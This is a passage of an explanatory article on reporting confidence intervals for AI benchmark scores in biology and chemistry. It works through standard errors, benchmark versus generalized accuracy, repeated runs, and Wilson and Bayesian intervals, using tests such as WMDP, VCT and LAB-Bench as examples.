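# Reporting confidence intervals and error margins for AI benchmark results in biology and chemistry

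## What a benchmark score is and what a margin of error adds

A benchmark for an AI model is a fixed set of questions, called items, with an answer key. A developer gives the items to a model, grades the answers and publishes a score, which is the share the model got right. In biology and chemistry, developers use these scores to judge whether a new model does better than an older one, or than human experts, on questions about work that could help somebody make a weapon. Many of these tests are short, and on a short test a gap of a few percentage points, such as 40% versus 44%, can come from luck alone. A margin of error estimates how large the effect of luck could be.

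In 2026, Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of practical virology. Anthropic had just updated the software that runs the test, and two older models ranked differently under the new and old software. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 with the new software, but with the old software Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic wrote that it did not consider these deviations meaningful, which seems right. Most readers see only one set of scores, and from the new set they might conclude that Mythos 5 knows more virology than Opus 5. To interpret the gap, they need to know how far a score on that test can move by chance.

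### Why developers run these tests

Anthropic's document is a model report, also called a model card or system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) defines a model report as the public record of a developer's safety testing for a newly released model. Many leading companies have committed to testing their models regularly for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological misuse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that companies cite the results to support important claims about how risky a model is.

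The claims are stated as thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. As one piece of evidence, Anthropic treats a score on the virology test as notable if it reaches 0.221, the average score of the human experts who took it. All three Claude models score so far above 0.221 that a few points either way would not put them below it. A few points matter much more when claiming that one model is more capable than another.

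Besides running benchmarks, developers ask experts to probe a model and run trials in which people attempt a task with its help. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological-risk tests of eight AI companies and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of such tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Benchmarks are also the only tests whose results readers can easily compare numerically over time and across companies, so small gaps between models attract attention. Ho and Berg add that a low score is fairly good evidence of low risk, while a high score is ambiguous. A margin of error can't resolve that ambiguity, because it describes how precisely a test measures, not whether it measures the right thing.

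### The main tests and their sizes

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests knowledge that borders on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its items are single-select, with one right answer among four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. The first version, in *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), had 4,157 items. The version that Li and colleagues published in conference proceedings later that year has 3,668. Of these, 1,273 are on biology and 408 on chemistry, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the same two counts.

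The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, contains problems about troubleshooting laboratory work, often with an image. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), an overview of AI reasoning models in science, reports that the original test has 322 items and that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio recommends a multiple-response format, in which the model must identify every correct statement and gets no partial credit, but some developers have used a single-select version. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% in the single-select format, while SecureBio measured 35% and 44% in the harder multiple-response format.

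VCT also comes in several sizes. Meta used a text-only subset of 101 items. VCT-V2, released in July 2026, has 279 items. Of these, 172 need images, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the other 107. If a report names "VCT" without an item count, the test could have had 322 questions or about a third as many.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests everyday tasks in biology research. Three of its subsets often appear in model reports. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can identify what to fix in a faulty laboratory procedure, SeqQA covers routine work with DNA and protein sequences, and Cloning Scenarios contains multi-step problems that would probably take a trained molecular biologist more than ten minutes each. All three are multiple-choice, with "Insufficient information" as an extra option.

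The public versions have 108, 600 and 33 items respectively, according to both *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) and Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* page, which documents a ready-to-run copy of the test. FutureHouse originally used a slightly larger private set and held some items back to keep them out of training data. Meta gives 82 items for ProtocolQA, but Inspect Evals lists that number for a different subset, SuppQA, so one of the two may be a mistake. Models have since come close to full marks on parts of LAB-Bench. In response, its makers built a harder successor that asks for open answers, which *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes. The successors to the three subsets have 125, 400 and 14 items.

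GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level, four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, drawn from a main set of 448. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question was selected only if both expert checkers answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts got it wrong. *USA* (2026) also lists an extended set of 546 questions. GPQA tests scientific reasoning, not misuse. Because GPQA Diamond includes physics, a score on its biology and chemistry questions alone is based on fewer than 198 questions.

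### Standard error, confidence interval and confidence level

Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways. The test contains only some of the items that could have been written, and some selections suit a given model better than others. A model may also answer the same item differently on another run, where a run is one complete pass through all the items. To account for the choice of items, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The published score is then an estimate of the average the model would reach over that whole population. A developer may instead care only about the items in the test, in which case only the variation between runs matters.

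If a model took many tests, each with 198 new questions of the same kind, its scores would vary around its true average. The standard error estimates the standard deviation of those scores. About two-thirds of them would fall within one standard error of the true average, and about 95% within two. Researchers can estimate this spread from a single set of results, without writing more tests.

A confidence interval is a range around the score, made by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions. That share is the confidence level, usually 95% by convention. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, as Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) explains for general readers. The distance from the score to either end is the half-width, or margin of error. For example, a score of 50% with a margin of error of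 7 points has an interval from 43% to 57%.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the success rate of the method that produces the intervals. If a hundred teams each drew their own sample of questions and computed an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value, and the teams could not tell which ones missed it. Saying that one published interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value requires a different kind of calculation, one that starts from a prior belief about the model's ability. Only about 83% of repeat scores would fall inside the first interval, because each repeat score has its own error.

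A higher confidence level needs a wider interval. For a score of 50% on 322 items, the half-width is 4.6 points at the 90% level, 5.5 at 95% and 7.2 at 99%, while one standard error is 2.8 points. Since "±" could refer to any of these, an interval needs a label saying which one it shows.

### The basic formula

On most of these tests an item is either right, and counts 1, or wrong, and counts 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of getting an item right, the variance of its result on one item is $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent items divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

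$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The published score serves as an estimate of the unknown $p$. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on VCT, which this example assumes had the original test's 322 items. Then $p(1-p)$ is 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.2436. Dividing by 322 gives 0.000757, and the square root of that is 0.0275, a standard error of about 2.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a half-width of 5.4 points and an interval from 52.6% to 63.4%. The two older models' scores, 0.55 and 0.59, both lie inside it. The three scores are therefore a weak basis for ranking the models, though the models may still differ in virology ability.

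This simple formula closely matches published intervals. Meta computed 95% intervals for four models on both WMDP parts by bootstrapping, a method that redraws the results at random many times and measures how much the average moves. Meta's own model scored 78.1% on the biology part with a published half-width of 2.3 points, and the formula also gives 2.3. Across all eight scores, the two methods agree to within 0.2 of a point.

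The half-width is largest at a score of 50%, so that score gives the cautious figure for each test:

| Test | Items | Standard error (points) | 95% half-width (points) | Questions in a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 8.7 | 17 | 1 |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | 108 | 4.8 | 9.4 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 6 |
| VCT-V2 | 279 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 8 |
| VCT, original | 322 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 10 |
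| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 12 |
| LAB-Bench SeqQA | 600 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 18 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 38 |

Only the biology part of WMDP has a half-width below 3 points. It alone can separate a score near 50% from a fixed mark 3 points away. On Cloning Scenarios a 3-point gap is a single question, and the interval around a score of 50% runs from about 33% to 67%. (Better formulas exist for tests that small, but they don't make the problem go away.)

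Longer tests narrow the interval, but the half-width shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many items. At a score of 50%, a half-width of 3 points takes about 1,070 items. Scores far from 50% have narrower intervals. At 90%, the half-width on the chemistry part of WMDP falls to 2.9 points, just under a 3-point gap.

Comparing two models is harder than comparing one model with a fixed threshold because both scores have error. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference between the scores is about 1.4 times that of a single score. Even on the biology part of WMDP, this margin is 3.9 percentage points when scores are near 50%, although comparing the models item by item usually reduces it.

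In Meta's results, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 83.2% on the biology part and Meta's model scored 78.1%, with half-widths of 2.0 and 2.3 points. The 5.1-point gap is larger than the two half-widths combined, so chance in the choice of items is unlikely to explain it. On the chemistry part, the same two models scored 65.9% and 64.6%, with half-widths of about 4.5 points. With margins that wide, the 1.3-point gap is almost no evidence of which model knows more chemistry.

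Rankings on short tests deserve the same suspicion. Reflection AI ran 13 models on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 items, and its own model Beam came first with 61%. The next four scored between 60% and 60.7%. For one run at 61%, the formula gives a half-width of 9.6 points. Reflection AI ran the test three times per model, which averages out some of the variation in the answers but not the variation from the choice of questions, because all three runs used the same 100. Reflection AI noted that one point separated the top five, which on a test this short amounts to a tie.

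## Choosing which uncertainty the interval should cover

Suppose a model takes a 322-item virology test many times. On every run it gets the same 142 items right and the same 77 wrong. On the other 103 its answers vary, and it is right half the time, so its average score is 60%. Only those 103 items change the score between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. After enough runs, the evaluator knows the model's average on this test almost exactly. But if the test's makers had written 322 other virology questions, the model might have scored higher or lower. Rerunning the existing questions does not reduce that uncertainty.

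Before calculating an interval, the evaluator has to decide whether it should cover the uncertainty from the choice of items or only the variation between runs. This decision depends on what the evaluator wants to claim, and it can change the width of the interval by a factor of four or more.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report separates two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the potential items similar to those. The model above has a benchmark accuracy of 60%, which is also the obvious estimate of its unknown generalized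 accuracy.

The same score estimates both quantities, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which one the evaluator meant. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, adds that evaluators often want to treat a benchmark's questions as representative of a larger set, which makes generalized accuracy a reasonable choice. Miller also recommends intervals for generalized accuracy, because the aim is to study the skill behind the answers rather than the particular questions on the test.

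Both quantities matter in biology testing. When Anthropic updated its testing software, Claude Opus 5's score on VCT moved from 0.59 to 0.55. If the items stayed the same, whether the update changed the score depends on benchmark accuracy, and the interval should cover only the variation between runs. Comparing how much virology Opus 5 and another model know requires generalized accuracy, because the test covers only a small part of virology.

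### Splitting the variance

Let $p_i$ be the model's probability of getting item $i$ right. If $p_i$ is 0 or 1, the result never changes between runs. Otherwise the result on one run has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p_i$ is one half. The within-item variance, $W$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the items. In the example, 103 items contribute 0.25 each and the rest contribute nothing, so $W$ is 103 × 0.25 / 322, or about 0.08.

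The between-item variance, $B$, measures how much the $p_i$ differ from one another. It is large when a model consistently answers some items correctly and others incorrectly, and zero when every item is equally hard for it. In the example, $B$ is 0.16.

Now suppose the model answers all $n$ items on each of $K$ runs, and the score is the average of all the answers. Averaging $K$ independent answers to one item divides that item's variance by $K$. Averaging over $n$ items divides the variance by $n$ again. If the items are fixed, nothing else varies, so for benchmark accuracy

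$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{W}{nK}$$

If the items are a random draw from a larger population, the average $p_i$ of the drawn items also differs by chance from the population's average. The variance of that difference is $B/n$. By a standard result, the law of total variance, the two parts simply add, and for generalized accuracy

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{B + W/K}{n}$$

For items scored right or wrong, $B + W$ equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average score. Here, 0.16 + 0.08 equals 0.6 × 0.4. With a single run, the formula for generalized accuracy therefore reduces to the basic formula from the previous section, so a developer who uses the basic formula on one run has already allowed for the choice of items.

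With 10 runs, the variance for generalized accuracy is (0.16 + 0.008) / 322, or 0.00052, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The correct 95% half-width for a claim about generalized accuracy is therefore 4.5 points. For a claim about benchmark accuracy, the variance is 0.08 / 3,220, or 0.000025, and the correct half-width is 1.0 point.

There is also a tempting mistake. Ten runs on 322 items produce 3,220 answers, and an evaluator could put $n$ = 3,220 into the basic formula. The half-width is then 1.7 points, which would be right for a test of 3,220 different items, each answered once. For 322 items answered ten times it is 2.6 times too narrow for generalized accuracy and 1.7 times too wide for benchmark accuracy. The table extends the example to other numbers of runs, with all half-widths in percentage points:

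| Runs | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | All answers treated as separate items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The same numbers can be applied to Anthropic's software update. If Anthropic ran each version once, and Opus 5's variances were similar to those in the example, the margin of error for the difference in benchmark accuracy would be about 4.4 points (3.1 × 1.4). The 4-point shift would fall just inside that margin, even though the margin leaves out uncertainty from the choice of items.

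Treating all answers as separate items causes an error about as large in practice. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. At the median, the interval from pooling all the answers was 2.05 times too narrow for claims about new problems and 1.96 times too wide for claims about the 99 tested. Once they allowed for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to separate.

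### Estimating the two parts from results

An evaluator can calculate the standard error for generalized accuracy without knowing $B$ and $W$ separately, by averaging each item's results over the runs and dividing the standard deviation of those item averages by the square root of $n$. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis in single-cell biology, uses this method. Each model attempts 394 tasks three times, so each task gets an average of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the 95% interval treats the 394 averages as independent observations. The paper's stated reason for treating the tasks as independent is that they use different datasets and prompts. Tests with several items on one passage or dataset need an adjustment, and so do very short tests.

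An interval for benchmark accuracy needs an estimate of $W$, which takes at least two runs. The raw estimate is too low. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly and answers it twice. The two results agree half the time, which makes the item's variance look like zero, so the estimate averages 0.125, half the true value. Multiplying by $K/(K-1)$, which is 2 for two runs, removes the bias. Chance in the answers also inflates the variance of the item averages, and subtracting $W/K$ from it gives an unbiased estimate of $B$. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that without such a correction the estimates stayed badly off no matter how many questions the test had, because the bias on each question doesn't average out.

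Some developers use a simpler method and report the standard deviation of the total scores from a few runs. This estimates only the variation between runs, and estimates it poorly. In Wang's simulated example, with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from question-level results. A "±" based on the standard deviation over three or five runs is therefore a rough estimate of how much the model's accuracy on that benchmark varies between runs, not a margin of error for its knowledge of biology.

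A developer with only one run can't estimate $W$. The basic formula still gives a safe interval for benchmark accuracy, since $W$ can't be larger than $p(1-p)$, but the interval will usually be too wide.

### Why more runs stop helping

Dividing by $K$ affects only $W$, so the variance for generalized accuracy can't fall below $B/n$, however many runs the evaluator makes. In the example, this limit corresponds to a half-width of 4.4 points. Going from one run to ten narrows the interval by 0.9 points, and going from ten to a hundred narrows it by another 0.1.

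Repeated runs can reduce the variance by at most a factor of $1 + W/B$, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. In the example the ceiling is 1.5, so unlimited runs would shrink the interval by 18%. On their programming problems the median ceiling was 1.34, and unlimited runs would have shrunk the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The gain was small because the models were consistent, with about 80% of problems on average having the same result on all five runs. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They expect a higher ceiling on tests with more items of medium difficulty.

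In biology, the amount that repeated runs narrow the interval differs greatly between models. In July 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed ran five small models five times each on the 717 biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. They measured how much each model's score changed when it reasoned step by step instead of answering directly. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, 87% of the variance in that difference lay between questions, and five runs narrowed the interval by 7% compared with a single run. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, almost none of the variance lay between questions, and five runs narrowed the interval by about half.

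A short pilot can show which case applies. Miller advises adding runs until $W/K$ is much smaller than $B$. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes applying that rule by running 100 randomly chosen items ten times, estimating both variances, and then setting the number of runs for the full test. In the 322-item example, $W/K$ is already a tenth of $B$ at five runs, so there is little reason to add more unless benchmark accuracy is the target.

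Lowering the temperature to make the answers repeatable doesn't get around the limit. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, so $B$ is 1/12 and $W$ is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each item is either always right or always wrong, and the scores look perfectly stable from run to run. $W$ falls to zero, but $B$, the part of the variance that repetition can't reduce, triples to 1/4.

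### The NIST comparison and mixed models

Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating both accuracies using data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test).

Three methods gave similar scores on GPQA Diamond but different intervals. The simple average calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The regression-free method uses repeated trials of each question without fitting a statistical model, while the generalized linear mixed model fits one. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than the regression-free method because it treats differences in difficulty between questions as random variation. For generalized accuracy, the simple average's intervals were valid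 but the widest of the three, and the mixed model's were the narrowest.

NIST also reports that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But each model's number of correct answers would typically vary by about 5 on a new set of 100, so a lead of 2 is almost no evidence that the second model would also do better on that set. A developer could truthfully report a significant difference between these models, and readers could wrongly conclude that one knows more than the other.

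A mixed model treats some influences on the results as fixed and others as random. The AI models are fixed effects, since the evaluator wants to know about those particular models. The items are random effects, since they stand in for a wider class. In a simple version, each AI model $m$ has an ability $a_m$, each item $i$ has a difficulty $d_i$, and the probability $p_{mi}$ that the model gets the item right follows

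$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m - d_i$$

The chance of success is 50% if ability equals difficulty and 73% if ability is one unit higher. Evaluators usually also assume that difficulties follow a bell curve. To estimate generalized accuracy, they average the chance of success over the whole curve, including difficulties that no item on the test has.

The extra precision comes from these assumptions, and they can fail. Item difficulties might form two clumps, one of textbook facts and one of laboratory know-how, instead of a bell curve. The simple version also assumes that a harder item is harder for every AI model, which would be wrong if one had trained heavily on virology papers and another on chemistry. NIST's finding that mixed models give similar scores with narrower intervals applies when the mixed model is well specified, and fitting one provides some ways to check that. I expect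 the plain formula to be easier to defend for a developer reporting one AI model's score on one short test.

An evaluator with many models and several runs can also use the method to estimate how hard each question is. On GPQA Diamond, the chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than the physics and biology questions. A generalized accuracy for the whole test therefore describes a population of questions with the same mix of subjects, and a different mix would have a different true value. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models.

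The method also separates variance between runs on the same question from variance between questions. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading simple tables and one on judging logical arguments. Their results on the table task varied less between runs but more between questions, so extra runs would narrow the interval more on the logic task.

### The objection that a fixed test needs no allowance for its items

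Developers test every model on the same items, so an interval that allows for items outside the benchmark can seem artificial. Ye (2026) argues in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that if the benchmark itself is of interest, a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty between them are not sampling noise. In the extreme case, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores exactly 50% every time, yet the basic formula still produces a wide interval.

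This is correct for claims about the items themselves, and sometimes only the items matter. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) discusses AI models that sort abstracts for a systematic review, a survey of all the research on a question. Once a model has sorted every abstract for one review, the results cover the whole population, and anyone who reports an interval has to say what wider population it applies to. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public.

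The questions in a biology or chemistry benchmark are rarely the only ones of interest. Someone who wanted a model's help with a weapon would ask different questions from the 322 in VCT. Leaving out the between-item variance therefore narrows the interval without strengthening the evidence about such help.

Psychologists have had the same argument. In 1973 Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains with a thought experiment. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them and finds a significantly higher result for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significantly higher result for verbs. Each result may hold for the words tested, but neither establishes anything about nouns and verbs in general. Similarly, two groups that each wrote a virology test could rank the same two AI models in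 opposite orders. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recounts that researchers in psychology and linguistics responded to the fallacy by adopting mixed models, with the words as random effects.

Treating a source of variation as fixed makes results look more precise. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives an example from a study in which three AI models rated language learners' answers. The ratings' measured reliability rose from 0.93 to 0.98 when the analysis treated those three models as the only raters of interest. The higher figure is valid only for claims about how those three models rate.

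### The objection that test items are never a random sample

The opposite objection is that the interval for generalized accuracy has no basis either, because nobody drew the items at random. Koplenig (2019) quotes the statisticians Richard Berk and David Freedman, who call the dependence of standard errors on random sampling "a matter of mathematical necessity". Most AI benchmarks do lack random sampling. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items and 7.0% used it exclusively. GPQA Diamond is far from a random draw of science questions, because its questions were filtered by how experts and non-experts did on each one.

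One response is to define the population more narrowly, as the questions the same writers would have produced with the same filter. The interval then estimates how much the score might have changed with another batch from the same process. For curated tests, a similarly modest recommendation is to read the interval as showing how sensitive the score is to the particular items included. It doesn't show how well the model would do on different kinds of questions.

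The objection doesn't justify the narrower interval either. If the items are unrepresentative, the score can be further from the model's wider ability than the formula implies, and leaving out $B$ understates the error even more. However, if the writers deliberately spread the items evenly across topics, the formula for random sampling can overstate the error. A critic who rejects any imagined population can still report accuracy on the benchmark items, but can't make claims about the model's knowledge of virology.

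Zhou and colleagues faced this problem with their programming questions, which were the most recent ones available. They called the random-sample interpretation an idealisation and reported results for both targets. A developer with several runs can do the same without further testing, provided they label each interval with its target. If there is room for only one interval and the claim is about capability, the interval for generalized accuracy is better.

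## Calculating the interval for one model's score

Once a developer has a model's result on every item, a 95% interval for the score takes a few minutes to calculate:

1. Save the result of every run on every item, not only the total.
2. Check whether some items belong together because they share a passage, figure, dataset or template.
3. Choose a method. For separate items scored right or wrong, the Wilson interval is a good default. Groups of items and repeated runs need an adjustment.
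4. Calculate the interval.
5. Check it for impossible values, such as an end above 100% or a width of zero.

The basic formula often fails the last check when a short test meets a capable model.

### Where the basic formula fails

Suppose a model gets 31 of the 33 public Cloning Scenarios items right. Its score is 93.9%, and the basic formula gives a standard error of 4.2 points and an interval from 86% to 102%. If the model gets all 33 right, $p(1-p)$ is zero and the interval has no width, even though 33 items can't prove that the model never makes a mistake.

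The lower end of the interval is wrong too, so cutting the interval off at 100% doesn't solve the problem. The formula estimates the spread from the observed score, so a score that is high by luck makes the spread look too small. If a model's true accuracy were 95%, it would get all 33 items right on about 18% of such tests, and each time the zero-width interval at 100% would miss the true value. With the other misses included, the formula's "95%" intervals would contain the true value only 81% of the time, a share statisticians call the method's coverage.

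Coverage also varies erratically with the true proportion and the number of items. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 items it is 95.2% if the true proportion is 0.106 but 91.1% if it is 0.107. For a true proportion of 0.5, coverage is 95.1% with 17 items but only 91.9% with 40. These jumps occur because the number of right answers is a whole number, so a tiny change in the true proportion can add or remove a possible score from the set whose intervals contain it. Textbooks often allow the formula when the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5 or 10, but Brown and colleagues showed that this rule doesn't guarantee good coverage.

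### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, asks which true accuracies are compatible with the observed score. For each candidate accuracy, it uses the standard error that the candidate itself implies, and it keeps the candidate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With $x$ right answers out of $n$ and $z = 1.96$, solving for the two ends gives

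$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

For a score of 31 out of 33, with $z^2$ = 3.84, the centre is (31 + 1.92) / 36.84, or 0.894. Under the square root, 31 × 2 / 33 is 1.88, and adding 0.96 gives 2.84, whose root is 1.685. Multiplying this by 1.96 / 36.84 gives a half-width of 0.090, so the interval runs from 80.4% to 98.3%.

The ends of the interval can be checked by calculating the standard error at each one. If the true accuracy were 80.4%, the standard error on 33 items would be 6.9 points, and the observed 93.9% would lie 1.96 standard errors above it. If the true accuracy were 98.3%, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and 93.9% would lie 1.96 standard errors below it. The interval extends further down than up because the standard error is larger at the lower end.

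The Wilson interval is centred on the score the model would have if it had answered about four extra items and got two of them right. The Agresti–Coull interval approximates this by adding two right and two wrong answers and then applying the basic formula. Without those added answers, the basic formula gives 79% to 99% for 33 of 37. For a perfect 33 out of 33, the Wilson interval runs from 90% to 100%, which is far more believable than exactly 100%.

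For tests of up to 40 items, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For longer tests they recommend Agresti–Coull because it is simple and nearly identical to the other two. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but they call it wastefully conservative. For a score of 31 out of 33, it runs from 80% to 99%, so the extra width is small in this case. The Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below 95% when the true accuracy is extremely close to 0% or 100%. On 33 items, it drops to about 84% at a true accuracy near 99.5%.

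### The Bayesian interval

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies seemed plausible before the test. The usual neutral choice is the uniform prior, written Beta(1, 1), which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The update adds the number of right answers to the first parameter and the number of wrong answers to the second, so with 31 right and 2 wrong, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(32, 3).

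The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 80.3% to 98.1%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. This range is called a credible interval, and a spreadsheet's inverse beta function returns both ends. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, given the prior and the data.

The prior affects the interval somewhat when a test is this short. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives slightly more weight than a uniform prior to accuracies near 0% and 100%, and its interval is about 82% to 99%. A developer could build a prior from older models' scores and get a narrower interval, but the interval would partly reflect the developer's expectations. A uniform prior is easier to defend in a safety report, where readers want to know how the model did on the test itself.

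### How far coverage falls on short tests

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how well these methods work at the sizes of specialised AI benchmarks. The basic formula relies on the Central Limit Theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

They simulated tests, so they knew the true accuracy each time. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each one they generated 200 sets of results for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. That made 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated the experiment five times. For each test they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

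With 100 items, the basic formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which resamples the results at random, also produced intervals with less than the stated coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to it even on the smallest tests, and they were narrower than the basic formula's intervals at equal coverage.

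The simulation drew true accuracies from a uniform distribution, which matched the Bayesian method's prior and gave that method an advantage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with other distributions and with fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%. When the prior didn't match, some Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but the problem shrank quickly as items were added. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good results don't depend on such a match.

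Coverage can also fall far below the 92.5% average when scores are high. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated tests of 10 to 250 items at true accuracies from 50% to 95%. At high accuracies with fewer than 50 items, the basic formula's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower. Strong models now score near the maximum on several biology tests, so this case is common.

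### When the basic formula is good enough

Miller instead advises evaluators to calculate standard errors from the Central Limit Theorem by default, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary scores. He limits this advice to tests with "a large number of questions" but sets no minimum, and in one example he applies the method to a 164-question coding test. Separately, he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions so that evaluators can detect a 3-point difference between two models.

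Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem works for tests with thousands of items. They deliberately set no minimum number of items either, because the number needed depends on the circumstances. The table applies both formulas to invented results on tests of five familiar sizes.

| Result | Score | Basic formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 of 33 | 93.9% | 85.8% to 102.1% | 80.4% to 98.3% |
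| 97 of 108 | 89.8% | 84.1% to 95.5% | 82.7% to 94.2% |
| 188 of 198 | 94.9% | 91.9% to 98.0% | 91.0% to 97.2% |
| 187 of 322 | 58.1% | 52.7% to 63.5% | 52.6% to 63.3% |
| 994 of 1,273 | 78.1% | 75.8% to 80.4% | 75.7% to 80.3% |

Above about 1,000 items, the choice of interval makes no practical difference unless the score is almost 0% or 100%. At a few hundred items, it makes little difference for scores near the middle but shifts the ends of the interval by about a percentage point for scores near 95%. Below about 100 items, the Wilson interval is clearly better. A developer can use the Wilson interval everywhere, as Bowyer and colleagues also argue, because it is no harder to calculate and works as well on long tests.

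### Related items

All the methods so far assume that items are independent. Suppose a test has four questions about one image of a laboratory gel. A model that misreads the image will probably get several of the questions wrong, so the four results carry less information than four results on separate images. This matters for generalized accuracy, because another version of the test would have different images, whereas for benchmark accuracy the images are fixed.

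Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for this situation. Let $s_i$ be the result on item $i$, $\bar{s}$ the average score and $g$ a group of related items. Then

$$\text{clustered standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

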